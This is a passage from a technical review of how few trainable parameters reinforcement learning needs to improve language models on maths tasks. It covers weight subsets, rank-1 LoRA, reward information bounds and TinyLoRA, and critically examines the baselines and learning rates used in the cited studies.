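Training 0.1 per cent of the weights, about 1.7 million, recovered 85.2 per cent of the gain, while random subsets of that size recovered almost none of it. The selection also stayed valid as the model changed, with 73 per cent of the original top 1 per cent still in the top 1 per cent after 1,000 steps of full training. In a short distillation run with a 4-billion-weight teacher, training the top 1 per cent of weights recovered nearly all of the average gain on AIME 2024, while random subsets of that size brought no improvement. In all of these tests, the model being trained had 1.7 billion weights and the tasks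 were maths problems, so the result may not carry over to much larger models.

Yu and colleagues repeated Mukherjee and colleagues' masking test for distillation, training only the weights that had changed in a full run. They also trained a random subset of the same size, a control the original test lacked. Training the selected weights worked nearly as well as full training, and training the random subset generally did worse. They drew only one random subset for each of their two models.

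Yet training only a random subset of the weights can work very well in reinforcement learning. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained 20 random subsets, each containing 1 per cent of the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Any two subsets shared only about 1 per cent of their weights, as expected by chance. Nearly all matched or beat full training on school and competition maths after 100 steps. Subsets as small as 0.05 per cent matched or came close to full training, but performance fell sharply at 0.01 per cent. Two models with 0.5 billion weights gave similar results, although training collapsed more often with random subsets than with all the weights.

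The learning rate probably explains most of the disagreement. Adewuyi and colleagues used 0.000001 for full training, 0.0001 for 1 per cent of the weights and 0.001 for 0.1 per cent. To a first approximation, a step of AdamW improves the objective by the learning rate times the sum of the gradients' sizes over the weights being trained. A random 1 per cent of the weights contains about 1 per cent of that sum, so it learns about 100 times more slowly unless the learning rate is raised 100-fold, as Adewuyi and colleagues did. The Fisher experiment trained every subset at the same rate of 0.0000005. Its random subsets may have been able to learn, but only slowly at that rate, which fits the steady rise in their scores with size.

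Adewuyi and colleagues explain their result by supposing that the model's outputs depend on a small number of directions in weight space, each spread over very many weights. If so, training any large enough random subset can move the model along all of them. They estimate that 44 directions account for nearly all of the sensitivity in one of their models. Their argument assumes that no single weight dominates any of these directions, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that training a chosen 0.1 per cent of weights can produce most of the improvement at an ordinary learning rate. Tuning the learning rate separately for the chosen and random subsets, on the same model, would show how much the choice of weights matters.

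## Rank-1 adapters that match full training in reinforcement learning

Developers who want to train fewer parameters usually use LoRA rather than picking out individual weights. LoRA trains an addition to the model, called an adapter, whose size depends on its rank. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares LoRA with full fine-tuning at ranks from 1 to 512. Its best-known result is that rank 1, the smallest possible, matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), researchers had already used LoRA with PPO to train LLaMA-7B on human preferences, and it did as well as full fine-tuning or slightly better.

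### Supervised fine-tuning fills small adapters

LoRA had a weaker record in supervised training. Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* that it learned less than full fine-tuning when they trained models on programming and maths, using either about 100,000 question-and-answer pairs or about 20 billion tokens of text. Schulman's team suspected that very large data sets exceed what an adapter can store, and varied the rank to find out when this happens.

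They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one pass through Tulu 3, a set of instructions with answers, and through part of OpenThoughts3, a set of worked reasoning. For each rank they tried several learning rates and kept the best result. High-rank adapters followed the same loss curve as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters followed it at first but then learned more slowly, and the slowdown came sooner at lower ranks. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, saw the same pattern when it trained models to write clinical notes. Ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind at 30,000 examples of about 1,000 output tokens each, while rank 8 and above still matched full fine-tuning.

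LoRA matched full fine-tuning only under certain conditions. Its best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, in both supervised and reinforcement learning. A fit to 14 models gave a ratio of 9.8, which Thinking Machines Lab cannot adequately explain. Runs of under about 100 steps may need a ratio closer to 15, because the matrix $B$ starts at zero and changes to $A$ have almost no effect until $B$ has grown.

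The adapter also had to cover the MLP layers, which process each token separately and contain most of the model's weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, an adapter on the attention matrices alone did worse than one on the MLP layers alone, although both had about 250 million trainable parameters. Extending the MLP adapter to the attention matrices didn't improve results. Large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning at every rank, but both methods did best with small batches.

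### Reinforcement learning at rank 1

Thinking Machines Lab ran its reinforcement learning tests with a simple policy gradient method that subtracts the average reward of each group of answers. It first trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and MATH. It avoided Qwen models here because their pretraining included data chosen to improve maths, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds. Rank-1 LoRA matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning within the noise, and LoRA worked well over a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning did.

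A larger test trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a bigger and generally harder set of problems, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. With the best learning rate for each setting, adapters of every rank had almost the same training curves as full fine-tuning. Scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests were also similar. With both methods, the models started writing longer answers in which they checked their work and backtracked.

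Matching curves early in a run are weak evidence, however. Thinking Machines Lab scales the adapter by its rank, so that the weights become

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA = W + \alpha\cdot\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i a_i^\top,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant, $b_i$ is a column of $B$ and $a_i$ is a row of $A$. The adapter is an average of $r$ rank-1 pieces. At the first step, every piece has the same expected update, so the average does too, whatever the rank. The curves were so close that the team worried that a bug had made the program ignore the rank. A shortage of capacity could show up only later in training, so the important result is that the curves stayed together.

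### How many bits a reward supplies

Thinking Machines Lab had expected small adapters to be enough because of how little information the reward carries. The update from one sampled answer is $G = S \cdot A$, where $S = \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)$ and $A$ is now the advantage. The training program can compute $S$ without knowing whether the answer is right. Anything the update reveals about the reward rule $R$ therefore comes through the single number $A$:

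$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A).$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the update gives about the reward rule, and $H(A)$ is the entropy of the advantage, a measure of how unpredictable it is. For a yes-or-no reward that the model earns with probability $p$, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The MATH runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, or 320,000 answers. The table shows the most information the rewards could supply at different pass rates $p$. For comparison, the last column gives the information gained from seeing the right answer to one question, which is $-\log_2 p$ if that answer can be written only one way.

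| Pass rate (%) | Bits per right-or-wrong reward | Most that 320,000 rewards can supply | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 320,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 150,000 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 26,000 | 6.6 |

A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, almost ten times the largest of these totals. Earlier research suggests that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could hold about 6 million bits. On that estimate, 160,000 parameters could hold all the information the rewards supplied, so even a rank-1 adapter may be far larger than necessary.

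SFT can supply much more information than reinforcement learning. Language models typically have a loss of around 1 bit per token, so 10,000 worked solutions of 500 tokens each would contain about 5 million bits. This is an upper estimate, since a model can learn to solve problems without memorising every solution word for word.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question. These 5.3 million answers provided at most 5.3 million bits of information. Thinking Machines Lab predicts that a low-rank LoRA could reproduce the result, but did not test this.

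The figure of 2 bits per parameter came from full networks. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) tested whether adapters can store as much by training them to memorise sequences of random tokens. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting them by storing them. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, and the amount was still rising when training stopped. Nobody has measured this for an 8-billion-weight model, but the estimate of 6 million bits looks reasonable.

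### What the bit count leaves out

The bound limits how much an update reveals about the reward rule, but not the update's size or what else it contains. The sampled answers also contain information, and training reinforces each correct answer in full.

Tan and colleagues measured how much information each method stores about its training examples by training a small adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions, once with SFT and once with GRPO. Both adapters reached about 94 per cent accuracy. The researchers estimated how much better each adapter predicted its training answers than comparable unseen ones, then subtracted the same difference for adapters trained on other additions. The SFT adapter had stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples, and the GRPO adapter about 57. GRPO could store this much because the model solved 77 per cent of such problems before training, so it often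 sampled the right answer and was rewarded.

GRPO learned almost nothing about answers that the model rarely sampled. In another test, the researchers planted random two-digit codes that the model could learn only from training. For a code that appeared 64 times in the data, the model sampled 1,536 answers over the run, and at most ten were right. GRPO stored none of the codes, while SFT stored those that appeared 64 times almost completely. A personal blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, reports 60 small runs in which a model had to learn a number between 1 and $N$. As the theory predicts, the number of attempts needed with a right-or-wrong reward grew with $N$, while supervised learning could copy the number from the example.

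Even if an adapter has enough capacity, training may not find a good solution with it. At rank 1, an adapter on only the attention matrices of Llama-3.1-8B would have about a million parameters, three times the number of bits that the MATH rewards could supply. Yet in Thinking Machines Lab's own reinforcement learning experiments on MATH, attention-only adapters did worse than MLP-only ones. This may be partly because parameter count is a poor measure of capacity. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tan and colleagues found that an MLP adapter stored more than four times as much as an attention adapter with about the same number of parameters. But even the attention adapter stored about 0.5 bits per parameter, and at that rate a million parameters would still have been enough to store all the information in the MATH rewards.

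How an adapter distributes its parameters over the layers also matters. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) reports that giving higher ranks to layers with larger gradients lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy by 4.5 points in GRPO training on GSM8K, compared with equal ranks and the same total number of adapter parameters. The same method helps in SFT. A larger adapter can also do harm. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), high-rank LoRA collapsed during GRPO training with a fixed number of passes through the data, and larger batches alone didn't prevent it. The paper attributes the difference from Thinking Machines Lab's results to a combination of batch size, training length and learning-rate schedule.

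### Richer feedback and the required rank

If the amount of information in the reward determines the rank an adapter needs, richer feedback should require a higher rank. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (Gernitis, 2026), a student project for a Stanford course, tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH with GRPO and three kinds of reward. One was given for the final answer, one for each reasoning step (from a model trained to judge steps) and one for each token (from an 8-billion-parameter teacher). The table gives accuracy on 100 unseen problems, averaged over three runs. The starting model scored 37.5 per cent.

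| Rank | Final answer | Each step (peak) | Each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 46.7 | 42.7 |
| 4 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 40.7 |
| 16 | 52.7 | 45.7 | 45.0 |
| 64 | 53.7 | 48.3 | 44.0 |
| 256 | 54.7 | 51.0 | 43.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 55.3 | 48.3 | 42.0 |

Rank 1 came close to full fine-tuning with every reward. The step rewards later caused accuracy to collapse at every rank and in full fine-tuning, because the model learned to write more and more steps without giving an answer. Gernitis concludes that the information in the reward does not determine the rank needed.

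That conclusion is too strong for runs this short. Each run had 100 steps with 16 answers per step, so the final-answer reward supplied at most 1,600 bits. The token rewards covered at most 2.5 million tokens. Even at one bit per token, a high estimate given that the teacher often agrees with the student, this is about as much as a rank-1 adapter for a model of this size can hold. The scaling by $1/r$ also predicts similar early progress at every rank. The results are noisy too. With the final-answer reward, rank 4 scored 8.6 points below full fine-tuning, although the project describes all ranks as being within one standard deviation.

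*When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) combines a right-or-wrong reward with feedback from a teacher. On GSM8K, the average reward stayed between 0.824 and 0.844 for adapter ranks from 8 to 128. The experiment lasted 100 steps and didn't include ranks below 8. A proper test of the prediction would use enough token-level feedback to exceed a rank-1 adapter's capacity several times over.

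### Replications and a conflicting result

Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide named after the original, describes a partial replication. The company trained SmolLM3-3B on maths problems for 500 steps, with a learning rate of 0.00001 for rank-1 LoRA and 0.000001 for full fine-tuning. Training rewards rose along matching curves, but the guide gives no scores on unseen problems. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* also reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small data sets, in both SFT and reinforcement learning, and that LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times higher.

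Months before Thinking Machines Lab's article, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Tina*, trained a distilled 1.5-billion-weight model with LoRA and a GRPO-style method. Their best model solved 43.3 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 23.3 per cent for the starting model. They also tested models that other developers had fully fine-tuned from the same starting point, and the best of these had the same score as theirs. They estimate that reproducing their best model would cost 9 dollars, although all their experiments together cost 526 dollars.

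On 30 problems, the number of correct answers rose from 7 to 13, with the higher score coming from the best saved version of the model in the run. Wang and colleagues suggest that LoRA works because it quickly teaches the model the format of good reasoning while leaving its knowledge mostly intact. Good scores after LoRA training are consistent with this explanation, but also with others.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, disagree that rank 1 is enough. They trained the same distilled model with full fine-tuning and over a dozen adapter methods, using a variant of GRPO for 1,024 steps, and tested each trained version on six sets of maths problems. Their published averages differ from the plain averages of the six scores, so the table gives both.

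| Training | Published average | Plain average of the six scores |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9 | 38.8 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 43.9 | 37.8 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 42.3 | 36.3 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5 | 34.5 |
| DoRA | 46.6 | 40.6 |
| VeRA | 40.7 | 34.9 |
| IA³ | 22.3 | 16.4 |
| MiLoRA | 18.0 | 13.3 |
| PiSSA | 0.2 | 0.1 |

DoRA adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. VeRA freezes random matrices and trains only scaling factors, and IA³ trains factors that rescale the model's activations. PiSSA initializes the adapter from the directions of a weight matrix with the largest singular values, and MiLoRA uses those with the smallest.

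Yin and colleagues conclude that RLVR needs a minimum number of trainable parameters, and that rank 1 and VeRA fall below it. But in the plain averages, even rank-32 LoRA didn't improve on the starting model, and rank 1 made it about two points worse. Since the larger adapter also failed to help, the problem is probably more basic than adapter size.

The learning rate is a more likely cause. Yin and colleagues used 0.00001 for both LoRA and full fine-tuning in the main comparison. They also report results for LoRA at a lower rate, but not at a higher one. Thinking Machines Lab found equal performance only when each method had its own best rate, so the two results don't contradict each other. DoRA's lead is also uncertain, since it scored 55.0 with a 7-billion-weight model, compared with 54.8 for ordinary LoRA.

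The failures of PiSSA and MiLoRA are harder to explain. Yin and colleagues argue that PiSSA failed because reinforcement learning avoids principal directions, as Zhu and colleagues had proposed. By that reasoning, MiLoRA should have done well, because it starts in non-principal directions. Yin and colleagues found that its changes ended up in the principal directions anyway, which they attribute to starting values too small to keep the changes in the non-principal ones. But ordinary LoRA starts by adding exactly zero to the weights, and it didn't collapse. Training PiSSA and MiLoRA at several learning rates would show whether they were unstable only at the one used.

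### Longer and harder tasks

Some evidence suggests that low ranks fall short on harder tasks, but it is not yet well controlled. In *RL Learning with LoRA*, the blogger kalomaze trained Qwen models at ranks 1, 4, 16 and 64. Rank 1 was nearly as good as full fine-tuning at keeping a list of names in alphabetical order. At putting shuffled sentences back in order, ranks 1 and 4 were clearly behind after 100 steps, though still improving. The gaps between ranks were wider still on maths problems with answers of up to 8,192 tokens.

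But kalomaze scaled the adapters by $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$ instead of $\alpha/r$, which makes the scale $\sqrt{r}$ times larger. Thinking Machines Lab found that early progress is the same at every rank with $\alpha/r$. If that holds here, higher ranks would learn faster from the start under kalomaze's scaling, and rank 64 would begin about eight times as fast as rank 1. The low ranks may therefore have been learning slowly rather than running out of capacity, which would fit kalomaze's observation that their rewards had not levelled off.

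*SRPO* (2026) introduces a method for long reasoning tasks and compares adapters with full fine-tuning. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 70.0 with rank 64, 71.7 with rank 128 and 73.3 with full fine-tuning. Qwen3-32B scored 78.3, 79.7 and 82.0. Full fine-tuning scored highest for both models, but its lead over rank 64 is only about one problem out of 30.

Judging by the bit count, agents that work through long tasks should need little capacity. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that an AI model may need to output a million tokens to do a task that takes a person an hour or two. A single pass or fail at the end then provides less than one bit per million tokens. If low-rank adapters fail on such tasks, the reason is unlikely to be that they lack room for the reward's information.

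For agents, the more immediate problem can be too few successes to learn from. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes training a 122-billion-weight model with SFT and then reinforcement learning, using a rank-32 adapter. In a trial with four attempts per task, the model fully completed only 16.8 per cent of the tasks at least once. A pass-or-fail reward would have taught it nothing on the rest. The developers instead rewarded partial progress, and the model earned some reward on 82.7 per cent of the tasks.

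### Why full training changes so many directions

If a rank-1 change is enough, it may seem odd that Mukherjee and colleagues found nearly full rank in the changes made by full fine-tuning. But a task usually has many solutions, and most of them have high rank. Suppose a 2-by-2 matrix needs to add $(1,1)$ to its output when the input is $(1,0)$, and no other input matters. Any change of the form

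$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}1&a\\1&b\end{pmatrix}$$

does this, whatever $a$ and $b$ are. The change has rank 1 if $a = b$ and rank 2 otherwise. A rank-1 adapter can only produce solutions with $a = b$, and it loses nothing by this. Full fine-tuning can change $a$ and $b$ separately, and has no reason to keep them equal.

In a real run, several things make such irrelevant entries differ. Each token contributes a rank-1 piece to a matrix's gradient, and thousands of tokens contribute pieces in different directions. Random sampling adds more variation because it affects which answers get a reward. AdamW then rescales each weight's update separately. Rounding can also raise the rank: the matrix with rows $(4,2)$ and $(2,1)$ has rank 1, but rounding its smallest entry to zero makes the rank 2. Rounding can't be the whole explanation, since Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank updates in fp32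 too.

If this account is right, most of the directions in a full update are unnecessary. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that keeps only the strongest direction of the change to each matrix, scales it up to the size of the whole change and adds it to the starting model. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* reports that models rebuilt this way reason almost as well as the fully trained ones, and that adding further directions makes little difference. The SGD runs by Mukherjee and colleagues are also consistent with this account, since they reached scores similar to AdamW's with changes in far fewer directions.

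Finding a good rank-1 change inside a finished full fine-tuning update shows that one exists, but not that training a rank-1 adapter would reach it. The runs on GSM8K, MATH and DeepMath are better evidence that training can reach such a solution directly, at least for maths problems and models with about 8 billion weights.

For the same reason, a full update with many strong directions doesn't prove that LoRA will fail. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned to follow multi-step procedures, such as handling a travel booking. LoRA scored 0.8 to 2.2 points lower on average than full fine-tuning. The paper attributes this gap to the many directions in the full update, of which the 128 strongest accounted for only 43 to 51 per cent of its squared size. But the number of directions doesn't prove that LoRA's low rank caused the gap, because full fine-tuning may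 have used many directions that the task didn't need.

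## Learning arithmetic word problems with 13 parameters

Rank-1 LoRA still trains about 3 million parameters in an 8-billion-weight model. If a right-or-wrong reward carries as little information as Thinking Machines Lab estimated, most of those parameters should be unnecessary. Morris and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model on school arithmetic by adjusting only 13 parameters with TinyLoRA, their much smaller adapter.

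### From LoRA to TinyLoRA

LoRA has to learn the directions in which it changes a matrix, and these take up most of its parameters. *LoRA-XS* (2024) introduced a method that takes the directions from the model instead:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma R V^\top.$$

Here $\Sigma$ holds the $r$ largest singular values of $W$, and $U$ and $V$ hold the matching output and input directions. Training adjusts only the $r$-by-$r$ matrix $R$. At rank 1, LoRA-XS trains one number for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, compared with 8,192 for LoRA.

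TinyLoRA also fixes the pattern inside $R$. It draws random matrices $P_1, \dots, P_u$ before training and learns only how much of each to use:

$$R = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u.$$

Take the earlier example matrix with rows $(9,2)$ and $(2,6)$, which stretches one direction by 10 and another by 5. At rank 1, LoRA-XS can only strengthen or weaken the first stretch. TinyLoRA with $r=2$ and one coefficient might draw the random matrix on the left below, and the LoRA-XS formula then gives the update on the right:

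$$P = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\2&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = v\begin{pmatrix}8&14\\-6&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Training can choose only $v$, which sets how far the matrix moves along this pattern and in which direction.

Several matrices can also share a coefficient, although each has its own pattern. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices each, so one coefficient per matrix makes 196 trained numbers. If each group of 16 matrices shares one, the twelve full groups and the remaining group of four need 13 numbers, or 26 bytes in bf16. The paper lists group sizes of 1, 8, 64 and 256, which would give 196, 25, 4 and 1 numbers, not 13. The list probably omits 16, because groups of that size also explain the 16 numbers reported for a smaller model with 252 matrices.

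The 26 bytes are useful only to someone who has the original model and can recreate the random matrices. As with ordinary LoRA, training changes nearly every entry of the adapted matrices.

Morris and colleagues tested several versions of the design on models with 3 billion weights. Using two singular directions worked slightly better than using one, but using more than two made results worse. For a given total number of coefficients, giving more matrices their own coefficient worked better than giving each group of matrices several. Sharing coefficients between matrices at a similar depth worked better than sharing them between matrices of the same type. Storing the coefficients in fp32 worked better than storing them in bf16, even after accounting for fp32 taking twice the space.

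### Accuracy on GSM8K

For the main experiment, Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. They went through the problems three times, with four answers per problem and no KL penalty. They tried seven learning rates at every adapter size and kept the best, averaged over three random seeds. This makes the comparison between sizes fairer than using a single learning rate for all of them.

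With reinforcement learning, training 13 parameters raised accuracy from 76 to 91 per cent, and training 120 raised it to 95 per cent. Training a single parameter added about 4 points. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT), accuracy was 83 per cent with 13 parameters and 84 per cent with 120, and SFT worked best with at least a million. Morris and colleagues conclude that such small updates succeed only with reinforcement learning, but SFT with 13 parameters achieved nearly half of reinforcement learning's 15-point gain, and Aghajanyan and colleagues had needed only about 200 parameters for supervised training on yes-or-no labels.

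The paper is inconsistent about which model this was. The abstract mentions an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the graph's caption names Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a later passage attributes the same graph to Qwen3-8B and gives 94.7 per cent for 13 parameters.

### Harder problems and the wrong baseline

In a second experiment, Morris and colleagues trained on 8,523 harder competition problems, with eight answers per problem. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of maths problems, with the share of full fine-tuning's gain in brackets. The first column gives the number of trained parameters for the 3-billion-weight model, then for the two 7-billion-weight models.

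| Trained numbers | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 16 or 13 | 37.1 (29%) | 50.1 (66%) | – |
| 63 or 49 | 39.9 (47%) | 49.6 (62%) | – |
| 252 or 196 | 45.0 (80%) | 53.2 (87%) | 43.7 (29%) |
| 504 or 392 | 46.1 (88%) | 54.4 (95%) | 52.8 (70%) |
| 8,064 or 6,272 | 45.2 (82%) | 53.8 (91%) | 52.9 (70%) |
| 129,024 or 100,352 | 46.9 (93%) | 54.6 (96%) | 55.0 (80%) |
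| All | 48.0 | 55.2 | 59.5 |

At face value, training 13 parameters recovers two thirds of the gain in the middle column. Almost two thirds of that gain comes from AIME and AMC, two contests with 30 and 40 problems, so the estimate is noisy.

The starting score is a more serious problem. The paper's table gives the untrained 7B model 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, but the graph for the first experiment gives 76. Morris and colleagues took the table's rows for no training and full fine-tuning from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study that applied GRPO to ten models. *SimpleRL-Zoo* lists the same scores for Qwen2.5-7B, the base model without instruction training, not Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

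The instruction-tuned model is much better at maths before any further training. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) measured it on the same six tests during their own TinyLoRA experiments in *How Low Can You Go*.

| Test | Base model, untrained (Zeng and colleagues) | Instruct model, untrained (Kulkarni and colleagues) | After training 13 numbers (Morris and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.7 | 91.8 |
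| MATH500 | 64.6 | 75.4 | 74.6 |
| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 41.2 | 27.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 36.8 | 36.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 16.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 54.5 |
| Average | 40.3 | 51.4 | 50.1 |

If Morris and colleagues started from the Instruct model, as they write, training 13 parameters may have improved nothing on average. The apparent gain would be the difference between two models that had not had this training. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the Instruct model a score of 75.5 on MATH, which supports the higher baseline. If they started from the base model, they mislabelled it, but the 66 per cent figure is still valid.

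The Minerva score fits the base model better, while the other five are close to the Instruct model's. The studies used different prompts, graders and length limits, so this comparison can't settle the matter. Testing the untrained model with the same program as the trained ones would settle it. Until then, the shares in the middle column are unreliable. Zeng and colleagues' table doesn't include the 3B model's starting score, so it is unclear whether the 3B column has the same problem.

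The size of the GSM8K gain also depends on the baseline. A score of 91 or 92 per cent is about 15 points above a baseline of 76, about 3 or 4 points above 88.2, and almost the same as 91.7. Kaitchup's newsletter article *LoRA but with Only 13 Parameters??* describes the result as a rise from about 88 to 91 and calls the experiments incomplete.

The starting score of 76 per cent may be low because the reward required an exact match, so a correct answer in the wrong format would count as wrong. The 3B model shows a similar gap. It reached 70 per cent in one of the GSM8K experiments after improving by over 10 points, but the table for the harder tests gives it 76 per cent with no training. Both models therefore seem to have started about 15 points lower in the GSM8K experiments than in other tests. Testing with a prompt that specifies the answer format would show how much of the gain remains.

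### Results on other models

TinyLoRA worked less well on Meta's Llama models. Morris and colleagues found that Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters, and needed about 500 to reach 85 per cent on GSM8K. Qwen models needed roughly a tenth as many parameters for the same performance, possibly because their pretraining data included similar problems.

Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5 per cent of full fine-tuning. The difference between 29 per cent for the 3B model and 66 per cent for the 7B model supports this trend only weakly, because the 7B baseline is in doubt. Morris and colleagues suggest that models with a trillion parameters may need to train only a handful for many tasks, but the largest models in their main results have about 8 billion.

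In an independent check, Kulkarni and colleagues trained ten models using GRPO and TinyLoRA, with all matrices sharing between 1 and 256 coefficients. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training up to four coefficients changed GSM8K accuracy by less than half a point. Even ordinary LoRA added only 2.9 points on MATH500, so this model had little left to gain.

The base model improved mainly when it sampled each token according to its probability, and much less when it always picked the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. With sampling, training 4 coefficients raised accuracy on MATH500 from 43.5 to 50.4 per cent, and training 256 raised it to 60.4. LoRA with 81 million parameters reached 72.0. With greedy decoding, the model scored 64.0 before training, and training 256 coefficients added only 3.1 points.

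The 256-coefficient adapter, when sampled, still did slightly worse than the untrained model with greedy decoding. Much of the improvement from training could come from making the model's choices less random. Lowering a single setting, the sampling temperature, would have a similar effect without any training, because it makes likely tokens more likely.

Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek base models improved by at most 1.9 points with up to four coefficients. They solved only 1 to 3 per cent of the training problems, and in at least 90 per cent of cases all four answers to a question received the same reward, which gives GRPO no learning signal. The adapter's size may therefore matter less here than the lack of correct answers. Training on easier problems would help to separate the two effects.

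### The argument that rewards filter out irrelevant detail

Morris and colleagues attribute the difference between reinforcement learning and SFT to how each method treats irrelevant features of an answer. A worked solution shows how to solve a problem, but it also has a particular length, layout and choice of words, and SFT trains the model to reproduce all of these. In reinforcement learning, features that make an answer more likely to be correct are correlated with high rewards. Irrelevant features aren't, so their effects on the parameters cancel out over many samples.

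A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose half of a model's answers write out intermediate results and half begin with "Sure", independently of each other. Answers with intermediate results are correct 80 per cent of the time, and the others 40 per cent. If the model makes a two-way choice with probability $p$, the expected policy gradient on the score behind that choice is

$$p(1-p)(r_1-r_0),$$

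where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the average rewards with and without the feature. For intermediate results, this is $0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.1$. For "Sure", it is zero. In SFT on an outside example that has both features, the push is $1-p = 0.5$ for each. With only 13 numbers to adjust, SFT may spend much of its limited freedom on imitating the writer.

But SFT on the model's own correct answers would filter out irrelevant features too. In this example, two thirds of the correct answers write out intermediate results, compared with half of all answers, so the average push on that feature is about 0.17. Half of the correct answers begin with "Sure", the same share as among all answers, so the average push on that feature is again zero. The argument therefore depends on where the answers come from and how the experimenter selects them, rather than on the loss.

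Morris and colleagues' derivation assumes, for simplicity, that the SFT examples are correct answers sampled from the model. This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and their argument gives little reason to expect a large gap between it and RL. RL's fresh samples have some advantage, because a fixed set repeats the same chance details on every pass. But over thousands of different questions, these details would largely average out too, and 13 parameters couldn't fit the details of each question separately.

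Morris and colleagues describe their SFT as off-policy and note that training on the model's own outputs might behave differently, but they report no such run. If the examples were GSM8K's own solutions, which are only a few lines long, SFT may even have taught the model to show less of its working. It is therefore unclear whether the reward or the source of the answers accounts for the gap between 91 and 83 per cent.

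None of the other TinyLoRA studies ran rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a few dozen parameters either. The nearest evidence is in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), which describes training a rank-32 LoRA adapter to match the output probabilities of a model already trained with reinforcement learning. With only 100 problems, the adapter reproduced that model's accuracy on MATH500 and GSM8K for all four pairs of models. A supervised loss with suitable targets can thus teach a small adapter what reinforcement learning taught a whole model. However, these adapters had millions of parameters rather than 13, or 0.27 to 0.49 per cent as many as the model.

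Limited information in the reward can't fully explain why 13 parameters were enough either. The GSM8K run scored 90,000 answers, which could supply up to 90,000 bits, while 13 bf16 numbers hold 208 bits. The adapter didn't store most of the reward information, so it could be this small because the task needed few changes to the model.

### What a handful of numbers can change

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge to solve these problems and that training only changes its style. In particular, it may learn to write longer answers, which often improves accuracy in maths. In their runs, adapters with more parameters tended to produce longer answers and earn higher rewards.

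A change of this kind can easily fit in a few bytes. The sentence "Put your answer in a box." takes up 25 bytes, one fewer than the 13 numbers do, and can greatly change a model's score if the checker looks for a box. Both the sentence and the adapter depend on a model that can already respond to them.

Kulkarni and colleagues made a useful change to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B that added no knowledge. They adjusted two coefficients, using a search method that tries out adapters and keeps the ones that score well. With greedy decoding, accuracy on GSM8K rose by 27.3 points, partly because the model stopped repeating itself in a loop, which had spoiled many of its answers.

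But longer answers don't explain every improvement. When Zeng and colleagues used full fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained more than 22 points on average, but it was the only one of their ten models whose answers didn't become notably longer. In Morris and colleagues' results, training 196 parameters recovered only 29 per cent of the gain for that model. Perhaps training a few parameters can lengthen answers but can't make whatever other change this model needed, though one model is too little evidence to be sure.

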